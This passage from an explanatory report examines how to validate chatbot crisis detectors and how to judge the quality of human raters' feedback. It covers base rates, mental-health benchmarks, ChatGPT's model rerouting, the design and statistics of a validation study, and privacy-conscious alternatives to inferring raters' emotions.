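An alarm still carries a lot of information, because it raises the chance that a user has stated such an intent about eightyfold, from 0.15% to 12%. But there are 7.4 false alarms for every correct one. Catching every case would raise the share of correct alarms only to 13%, while reducing the false alarms has a much larger effect:

| Specificity | False alarms per million users | Alarms that are correct |
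|---|---|---|
| 95% | 49,925 | 2.6% |
| 99% | 9,985 | 12% |
| 99.9% | about 1,000 | 57% |
| 99.99% | about 100 | 93% |

Specificity has to be measured over a user's whole week rather than per message. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of messages and its errors are independent, a user who sends 50 messages in a week has a 39% chance of at least one false alarm. Errors for the same person probably cluster, which would lower this figure, but a company that advertises 99% specificity should still say whether it measured that per message, per user-week or in some other unit.

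### What a company may do at 12%

With 7.4 false alarms for each correct one, an automatic response is worthwhile only if the good it does one person in danger outweighs the combined harm it does to 7.4 people who aren't. A gentler answer easily meets this standard, whether the chatbot asks if the user is safe, mentions a crisis line, or takes longer over its reply. Someone who was only quoting a song may be irritated but loses very little.

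Sending the police fails the same test. An unexpected visit can frighten or humiliate someone who was never in danger, and it could make a real crisis worse. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it wasn't referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy. A month later it said it was working out when to contact emergency services about a teenager whose life was in imminent danger and whose parents it couldn't reach. That would be a much narrower policy than acting on an alarm alone.

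Discarding feedback from users flagged as distressed would be wrong even if every flag were correct, because it does nothing to protect them. A suicidal user who rates an answer as cold may be better placed than anyone to judge it. If a company deleted ratings from flagged conversations, it would lose evidence about whether its crisis responses help, along with the ratings of everyone flagged by mistake.

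Telling a parent or friend is harder to justify. It could save a life, but it also reveals something private, and for some teenagers the parent is the source of the distress. Human review makes it easier to justify. Suppose reviewers dismiss 95% of the false alarms and confirm 90% of the correct ones. Of the 11,335 alarms per million users, they would pass on 1,215 correct ones and about 500 false ones, so 71% of the messages sent would concern someone in danger. But the number of people in danger for whom no message is sent would rise from 150 to 285, because reviewers would dismiss 135 correct alarms.

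Among 900 million users, the hypothetical detector would also raise about 10 million alarms a week. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take around 21,000 people working full time. OpenAI describes its team as small, so it must send reviewers far fewer cases than this, partly because only teenagers with linked accounts and adults with a trusted contact can trigger these alerts. It may also set a higher threshold for alerting than for rerouting, which would be sensible but would miss more people.

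### Who tests the chatbots, and who pays

Outside tests in 2026 mostly measured how chatbots reply to people in crisis, which is easier to observe than how a company's detector works. Spring Health, a mental health care company, developed and paid for one such test, VERA-MH (Validation of Ethical and Responsible AI in Mental Health). *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes how one language model plays 100 invented users while another judges the chatbot's replies by answering up to 35 short questions. The questions cover whether the chatbot notices possible risk, asks about it, guides the user to human help, is supportive, and keeps to the limits of an AI system.

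Bentley and colleagues checked an earlier version of the automated test with 90 conversations and six clinicians, all employed by Spring Health. The clinicians' agreement with one another, corrected for chance, was 0.77, and the main AI judge's agreement with their consensus was 0.81. The four AI judges tested caught 77% to 85% of the behaviour the clinicians considered potentially very harmful, so passing the automated test doesn't guarantee safety.

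The clinicians' ratings also show that GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 usually noticed signs of possible risk but often didn't follow them up. The clinicians recorded a failure to notice possible risk in only 1.5% of ratings, but in 53% they recorded a failure to ask whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was safe.

That 1.5% does not show that detection is solved. In the current version of VERA-MH, 90 of the 100 invented users are at some risk of suicide. The detector from the example above would be right in 99.9% of its alarms among these 100 users, compared with 12% among ordinary users. The scoring also treats a false alarm as a minor fault. Belli and colleagues warn against using the detection score as a separate measure of accuracy. They test only the text that a model produces, not pop-up messages or human review.

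The company mpathic, which AI developers pay to improve how their models handle conversations with distressed users, released a test called mPACT in May 2026. According to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues*, 50 licensed clinicians designed 300 role plays about suicide, each 10 to 15 turns long, and the company tested six models. The models handled explicit risk better than subtle risk, and did worse on eating disorders, where a user may present a dangerous diet as discipline or fitness. Clinicians rated the replies, which avoids the weaknesses of an AI judge. But mpathic's *New AI Benchmarking Reveals Leading AI Chatbots––Including Claude, ChatGPT, and Gemini* (2026) names the best performers without giving scores. The company discloses that it works with developers whose models it may have tested, and says it applies the same standards to all of them.

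Scale AI, which produced DistressBench, has a commercial interest too. Meta owns a large stake in the company, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 came first on the benchmark. Rein and colleagues had clinicians write 718 conversations and the criteria for a good reply to each. Muse Spark met 88.4% of the criteria, weighted by importance, compared with 71.4% for the median model. It also wrote the longest replies, and longer replies have more chances to meet a criterion. Adjusting for length moved it to seventh place.

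DistressBench confirms that recognising a crisis isn't enough. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, it left out at least one step towards help that the clinicians had asked for, such as a particular crisis service. The omission was usually partial, since 94.5% of a sample of these conversations still offered some route to human help, but 5.5% offered none. A better detector would not help those users, because the model had already recognised the crisis.

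All three tests use invented conversations. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) argue that nobody knows how closely such tests resemble what people really write, and they audited more than 20,000 real conversations with a chatbot built for mental health support. Stamatis works for Slingshot AI, which has an interest in the outcome. Real conversations are the right data for measuring false alarms, but companies hold most of that data.

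### Users who didn't want to be rerouted

ChatGPT's router drew complaints as soon as users noticed it in September 2025. People who had paid to choose a model found that ChatGPT replaced it when a conversation became emotional, and that they couldn't turn this off. Nield's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* quotes one who called the model menu "UI theater". *Complaints about secretly switching models*, a post on OpenAI's forum, accepts the newer model but objects that the screen still showed the old one's name.

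In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied that the system was a test, that it switched models temporarily and one message at a time, and that ChatGPT would say which model was active if asked. He compared it to the way ChatGPT sends difficult problems to a reasoning model. A note reading "Used GPT-5" sometimes appears under a rerouted reply, according to help text quoted in another forum thread, *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)*.

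Turley's answer addresses secrecy only for users who think to ask. It also describes a wider target than OpenAI had announced. The Decoder points out that the original plan was to reroute people in acute distress, while Turley described "sensitive and emotional topics". Someone writing a eulogy is dealing with an emotional topic but may need only help with the writing. The Decoder also reports that in one user's tests, harmless personal messages and questions about the chatbot's own persona went to a stricter model. These tests can't establish an error rate, but the results are what one would expect from software that detects topics rather than distress.

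False alarms harm these users more than the word "gentler" suggests. According to The Decoder, some found the newer models cold, and harmless romantic language in their stories sometimes changed how the chatbot behaved. Neurodivergent users who relied on ChatGPT to organise their thoughts also objected. If people learn that mentioning sadness gets them a model they dislike, some will stop mentioning it, which will make their distress harder to detect.

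A visible note under every rerouted reply would address much of the complaint with almost no downside. Letting users turn the router off is harder to justify, because someone might do so while well and need it six months later. OpenAI could let adults opt out of rerouting for emotional topics but keep it for explicit statements of intent, where the evidence is strongest and missing a case is most dangerous.

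### Fatigue in the people who review

The reviewers who read these alerts can also miss people in danger, especially late in a shift. In the example above, they confirmed 90% of the correct alarms. If that fell to 80% when they were tired, they would dismiss correct alarms about another 135 people per million users. A company might therefore want to detect fatigue in its reviewers. It could test a fatigue detector against a firmer criterion than it has for an emotion detector, because fatigue affects performance, which the company can measure.

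Sleep researchers test alertness by having a person press a button each time a signal appears at an unpredictable moment. They commonly count a response slower than half a second as a lapse. The test doesn't require asking the person how she feels or guessing from her face. A review team could get a measure closer to its own work by mixing in conversations that experts have already judged and recording which ones each reviewer gets wrong.

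A fatigue detector, based on slow blinks or hours worked, has to predict when reviewers will miss planted cases. If they miss 20% of those cases when the detector flags them as tired and 10% when it doesn't, the flag is useful, regardless of how tired they say they are. There is no equivalent measure for anger. The closest is whether a second rater overturns the first rater's mark, but two alert raters can disagree about a chatbot's answer for good reasons.

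Reviewers also lapse because they are bored or because a quota leaves them two minutes for each case, and a break won't change the quota. Obvious signs of carelessness can also mislead. Among the students who labelled Setswana tweets, speed had no meaningful association with agreement, and Hata and colleagues' online workers stayed accurate for months. A camera that measures blinking would be useful only if it predicted errors better than time on shift does. It would also be intrusive, even though the EU's workplace ban on emotion inference doesn't cover tiredness. If reviewers miss more of the planted cases after their fifth hour, the company can shorten the shift and have someone else reread the last hour's alerts without installing a detector.

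## Running a validation study, and alternatives to emotion detection

An anger detector is harder to test than a fatigue detector, because many pairs of chatbot answers have no correct choice that a developer could plant as a check. The developer can still run a useful test in a few weeks without asking anyone to label an emotion.

### Deciding what counts as a bad mark

The developer should first write down what the detector would change. This should be a decision that a study can inform, such as "Delete every mark with an anger score above 0.8", rather than a general aim like "understand our raters better". The decision also determines how much worse the flagged marks must be than the others to justify acting on them. Asking a rater again takes a few minutes, so a modest difference could be enough. Deletion needs a difference large enough to make up for the lost data.

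The developer then needs a criterion for a bad mark. One is whether the rater reverses her judgement when she sees the same pair again later. Another is whether the mark disagrees with a verified answer, such as a citation that somebody has looked up. More emotion labels won't help, since they could only confirm that the rater was angry.

People also reverse judgements they make when calm, so the study needs marks made in that state for comparison. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, and repeated six of the pairs within and across sessions, shuffling the layout so that people wouldn't recognise them. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions changed their answers about 6% to 20% of the time, and more often on pairs they found hard.

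The rate may be higher for chatbot answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared answers to their own questions, then compared the same answers again three days later. They preferred the same answer both times in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). In some of the other 24, they may have switched to a tie rather than to the other answer. Strong preferences lasted more often than slight ones (74% against 59%), but that gap could be due to chance because there were so few comparisons.

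Reversals also miss any mistake that a rater repeats. If she believes the invented court case is real on Monday, she'll probably choose the same answer on Thursday. And if she changes her mind, her first judgement may have been the right one. Verified answers avoid both problems but exist only for some tasks, so the developer should use both criteria and report the results separately.

### Choosing which marks to re-rate

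The marks should come from the raters and tasks that the filter would cover, with the usual mix of languages, subjects and shifts. If the detector flags one mark in ten, a random sample of 1,000 would contain only about 100 flagged marks, so it's more efficient to draw equal numbers of flagged and unflagged marks.

Raters shouldn't see their earlier choices or know which marks the detector flagged. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) describes repeating pairs of answers after a substantial delay, with their order reversed. Without the swap, a rater who always picks the answer on the left would look perfectly consistent. The delay should be the same for flagged and unflagged marks, and long enough for anger to pass.

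### How many marks the study needs

Suppose the developer wants to be able to tell a 15% reversal rate among flagged marks from a 10% rate among unflagged ones. By convention, the test should have a 5% chance of finding a difference when none exists, and an 80% chance (its power) of finding this one if it does. The number of marks needed in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.8416)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

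where p₁ and p₂ are the two reversal rates. Here that is 7.849 × (0.1275 + 0.09) / 0.0025, or 683 flagged and 683 unflagged marks. For 90% power, 1.2816 replaces 0.8416. Smaller differences need far more marks, and so do higher background rates:

| Reversals, unflagged | Reversals, flagged | Marks per group, 80% power | Marks per group, 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 197 | 263 |
| 10% | 15% | 683 | 915 |
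| 10% | 12% | 3,839 | 5,139 |
| 30% | 35% | 1,374 | 1,839 |

At three minutes per mark, re-rating 1,366 marks takes about 68 hours, which is little work compared with installing a detector. If a fifth of the marks never get a second judgement because raters leave, the developer should start with 854 marks per group.

The formula also assumes that the marks are independent, but marks from one rater tend to resemble each other. If each rater supplies 20 marks, all from the same group, and the correlation between them is 0.05, the required number rises by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, to 1,332 per group. Taking ten flagged and ten unflagged marks from each rater avoids most of this increase, because each rater's flagged marks are then compared largely with her own unflagged marks.

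Even a clear difference in reversal rates, 15% for flagged marks and 10% for calm ones, wouldn't by itself justify deleting the flagged marks. If a calm judgement departs from the rater's usual preference with probability e, two calm judgements differ with probability 2e(1 − e), so a 10% reversal rate implies that e is about 5%. If a flagged mark departs from her usual preference with probability f, and she is calm the second time, the reversal rate is f(1 − e) + e(1 − f). A rate of 15% implies that f is about 11%. Asking her again would be easier to defend than deleting the flagged marks, because deletion would discard about eight marks that reflect her usual preference for every one that doesn't.

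### Setting the rules in advance

Before starting, the developer should fix the number of marks to collect and the result that would justify each decision. Someone who checks the results at ten evenly spaced points, and stops as soon as the difference looks significant, has about a 19% chance of finding a difference that doesn't exist, instead of 5%. If the planned study finds no significant difference, the developer should leave the detector out rather than keep collecting marks until one appears.

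The plan should also test whether inferred emotion improves predictions of reversals (incremental validity) beyond easily measured predictors, such as time spent on the pair, hours into the session, the rater's past accuracy and the strength of her preference. The developer should run this test on raters whose marks it did not use to fit the predictions.

The time a rater spends is useful only when compared with that rater's own habits. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), one annotator compared stories so quickly that the researchers considered dropping the data. They kept it because the annotator was a professional reader whose pace stayed steady and whose judgements didn't skew the results.

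In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioural variables explained almost none of the differences in how consistently annotators rated similar prompts.

The developer should report flag rates and reversal rates for each group of raters as well as overall. A study sized for the overall comparison will usually be too small to estimate these rates well for each group. With 683 flagged marks spread evenly over five groups, a 15% reversal rate in one group has a margin of error of about six points. The developer should collect extra marks from small groups or state that the study doesn't show whether the detector works for them.

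### How the study can mislead

A detector can pass this test without finding any marks that anger has spoiled. Hard comparisons frustrate people, and people also reverse them more often. Suppose raters reverse 20% of their judgements on hard pairs and 5% on easy ones, whether or not they are angry:

| | Flagged marks | Unflagged marks |
|---|---|---|
| Hard pairs | 400 | 200 |
| Easy pairs | 200 | 400 |
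| Reversals | 90 (15%) | 60 (10%) |

This produces the difference the study was designed to find, even though anger has no effect on anyone's judgement. The developer can check for this by comparing flagged and unflagged marks on the same pair, or on pairs that divided other raters to the same degree. If the difference disappears, the detector was finding hard pairs, which disagreement between raters would identify without any emotion inference.

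Regression to the mean is another risk. Extreme results are partly luck, so a second measurement tends to be less extreme. Suppose 100 raters all have a true reversal rate of 10% and each re-rates 20 marks. By chance, the ten with the most reversals will have reversed a little over 20% of their marks. If the developer sends those ten on a wellness course, their rate will fall back to about 10% even if the course does nothing. The same thing happens to single marks, because an angry mark is often the lowest on the scale and can only change by rising. Flagged marks therefore need a comparison group of unflagged marks with the same value.

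Raters may also behave differently because they know someone is watching. *DAiSEE* (2016), a collection of webcam recordings of students, calls this the Hawthorne effect. *How we browse* (2021) looked for it by comparing how much people browsed in the first and second weeks of a study, and found no significant difference. This is weak evidence against the effect, because people knew about the recording in both weeks, and someone who starts avoiding embarrassing sites may browse just as much as before.

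A rater who knows that software scores her comments for anger can stop swearing. She has a stronger reason to do so once the filter starts deleting marks, so a good result in a pilot may not last. The developer should keep a random sample of flagged marks after launch and repeat the test on them.

### Asking again and planting known answers

Some of the study's methods could replace the detector. A developer who suspects that a mark is unreliable can ask for a second judgement the next day and, if the two conflict, record the pair as close to a tie. Doing this for every mark would double the number of judgements, but Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that repeating a small subset is enough to learn something about the quality of the data. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) proposes a check that avoids exact repeats. If a rater prefers A to B and B to C, she should also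 prefer A to C. The proposal is theoretical, and a rater could reasonably break the rule if she values different things in different comparisons.

Planted items with known answers measure errors directly if they are as hard as the real work. A pair of identical answers can expose a rater who isn't reading, but an angry rater can still see that the answers are the same. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) trained a chatbot called Sparrow using only raters who passed at least 75% of their comprehension checks. Those raters still agreed on the best of three answers only 67% of the time.

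Ghafouri and colleagues found inconsistency even among annotators who passed attention checks. One annotator rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a friendly reply, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. The researchers argue that people often have no real preference about such an exchange but give a number because they are required to. Unlike an anger detector, a "no preference" button would help with this problem.

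Filtering out inconsistent people also has side effects. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent annotators from a set of harm ratings, the majority verdict changed for 18.6% of the prompts. The more consistent half of the annotators also rated prompts about 13 points more harmful, on a 100-point scale, than the less consistent half did. Part of that difference may come from the scale's upper limit, since someone who rates nearly everything at 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues don't know whether such filtering improves the trained model, so a developer would have to validate this filter too.

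### Written reasons and individual raters

A short written reason gives the developer something to check. If a rater writes "This case doesn't exist," a reviewer can look the case up, however rude the comment is. Reviewers can also use reasons to judge fairness separately from tone, as the Qwen Team did with engineers' complaints. Keswani and colleagues recommend collecting reasons because they couldn't tell from choices alone why people had changed their minds. Someone who later gave weight to fewer of the patients' characteristics might have been tired, or might have worked out what mattered most to her. However, writing reasons takes time, and people can invent them after choosing.

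Developers can also model each rater individually instead of treating raters as interchangeable. The simplest way is to subtract a rater's average from her marks. If she usually gives 2 out of 5 and a colleague usually gives 4, a 3 is favorable from her and unfavorable from him. This corrects for a habitually harsh rater without inferring why she is harsh. It doesn't correct for a rater who is harsher than usual one afternoon, and it would wrongly raise her marks relative to her colleague's if her average was low because she had received worse answers.

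More elaborate models learn what each person values. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, who proposed the rater-state hypothesis, cite earlier work in which models that kept annotators' views separate could outperform majority votes on subjective tasks. In Keswani and colleagues' study, models trained on one person's kidney choices predicted that person's other choices better than a model trained on everyone's. The pooled model was a fine-tuned GPT-2, a different and now very old design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of personal data. Changing preferences also limit how well personal models can work. One type had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the people with the least stable choices than for those with the most stable.

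### How raters read and move the mouse

What a rater does on the page gives some information about her judgement, and using it doesn't require a theory of emotion. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025), 300 people compared 1,000 pairs of chatbot answers on a screen that blurred the text except where they pointed the mouse. Three people judged each pair.

Participants reread text in 54% of trials, most often from the answer they eventually chose. Those who agreed with each other reread more often, while those who disagreed switched between the two answers more often and read more slowly (338 milliseconds per word, compared with 315). These differences are too small to justify rejecting any single judgment. People who agree can also both be wrong, and two answers of similar quality could cause both the hesitation and the disagreement. Still, a developer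 could add these measures to the simple predictors and test whether they help.

The recordings also show that people skipped more words towards the end of an answer, especially in the one they rejected, so even a calm rater could miss an invented court case in the last paragraph. de Langis and colleagues suggest asking comprehension questions about the later part of each answer. Some people in a pilot also complained that the study's blurred screen slowed them down.

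In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) left the text visible. About ten times a second, they recorded the mouse position and a webcam-based estimate of where the person was looking. The final dataset covers 59 online workers, who asked chatbots about topics of their choice and compared two answers side by side in 695 tasks. A model given only the text predicted their preferences with 55% accuracy, barely better than guessing. Adding mouse and gaze data raised this to 64%. People tended to spend longer on an answer they liked and to read further into it.

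The 64% accuracy is probably an overestimate, because Chang and colleagues chose the 50 most useful features using all the data, including the comparisons they later used to test the model. With every feature included, accuracy was 61%, which is the safer figure.

They also used the predicted preferences to train eight small language models, and had GPT-4.1 mini score the results out of 10. Training on predictions from text alone raised the average score by 0.12 points, and training on predictions from text and mouse data raised it by 0.35. Adding gaze data from the webcam, the most intrusive part of the system, reduced the gain to 0.19.

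These signals predict which answer a person prefers, not whether their mark is wrong. They would be a poor way to filter out wrong marks, because even at 64% accuracy the prediction would contradict 36% of all marks. They are more promising where users leave no marks, which is most of the time.

The loss of privacy is substantial. People know they are giving feedback when they press thumbs-down, but few expect a company to record every mouse movement, and Chang and colleagues warn that their work could encourage companies to do so without consent. The EU's ban on inferring emotions in the workplace seems not to cover predicting preferences, but the recordings are still personal data. A developer who wants this data should ask for consent, leave the webcam off, and keep a few summary figures instead of the full recordings.

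### Asking raters and changing the work

A developer worried about raters' state can ask them about it, as long as the answers don't affect their pay or marks. Glaese and colleagues surveyed raters after tasks that involved harmful language. Raters reported a worse effect on their well-being than from similar tasks without such language in 12 of 533 surveys (2.3%) after trying to make Sparrow break its rules, and in 13 of 209 (6.2%) after reading and judging conversations. They could skip any task without penalty, but one pointed out that even being asked to consider a topic could be upsetting. Those judging conversations also had to read them before deciding to skip.

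The surveys measured raters' well-being, not the quality of their ratings, and would have missed anyone who had left because of the work. But Glaese and colleagues used the comments to improve their instructions, and a skip button lets a distressed rater stop before giving a rating she doesn't trust, without any need for emotion detection.

There is little evidence that breaks improve labels. In *BanglaMemeX* (2026), annotators labelled memes in blocks of 45 to 50 minutes, with breaks of 10 to 15 minutes and a soft limit of about 40 to 50 memes a day. The researchers set the limit after annotators reported struggling to recognise sarcasm and offensiveness beyond it. The limit is sensible, but the study had no comparison group. *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (2026) found similar agreement in labelling sessions of quite different lengths, though the researchers hadn't assigned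 people to sessions at random. A developer could test whether breaks help its own raters by randomly assigning half of them to shorter sessions and comparing scores on planted items.

Bonuses look less promising. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), where people corrected labels suggested by an AI system, paying the best performers extra made no meaningful difference. Raters' beliefs about what happens to their work may matter more. *Breaking Monotony with Meaning* (2012) reports an experiment in which 2,471 online workers labelled images. Average quality was 93% among those given a meaningful purpose for the work, 90% among those given no context, and 88% among those told their labels would be thrown away. The differences are small, but a filter that deletes angry marks would also throw away some raters' work, and those raters might take less care with the marks that remain.

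Finally, the developer can audit raters' judgements instead of inferring their emotions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest tracking how preferences change with session length, gaps between judgements, the share of distressing prompts a rater has recently seen, and the dates of changes to instructions or vendor policies. Most of this data is already in the company's logs. It can't prove what caused a change, since a new batch of prompts may arrive in the same week as a new quota. But the company can change the quota for half the teams and see whether their scores on planted items recover, without deleting anyone's judgements.
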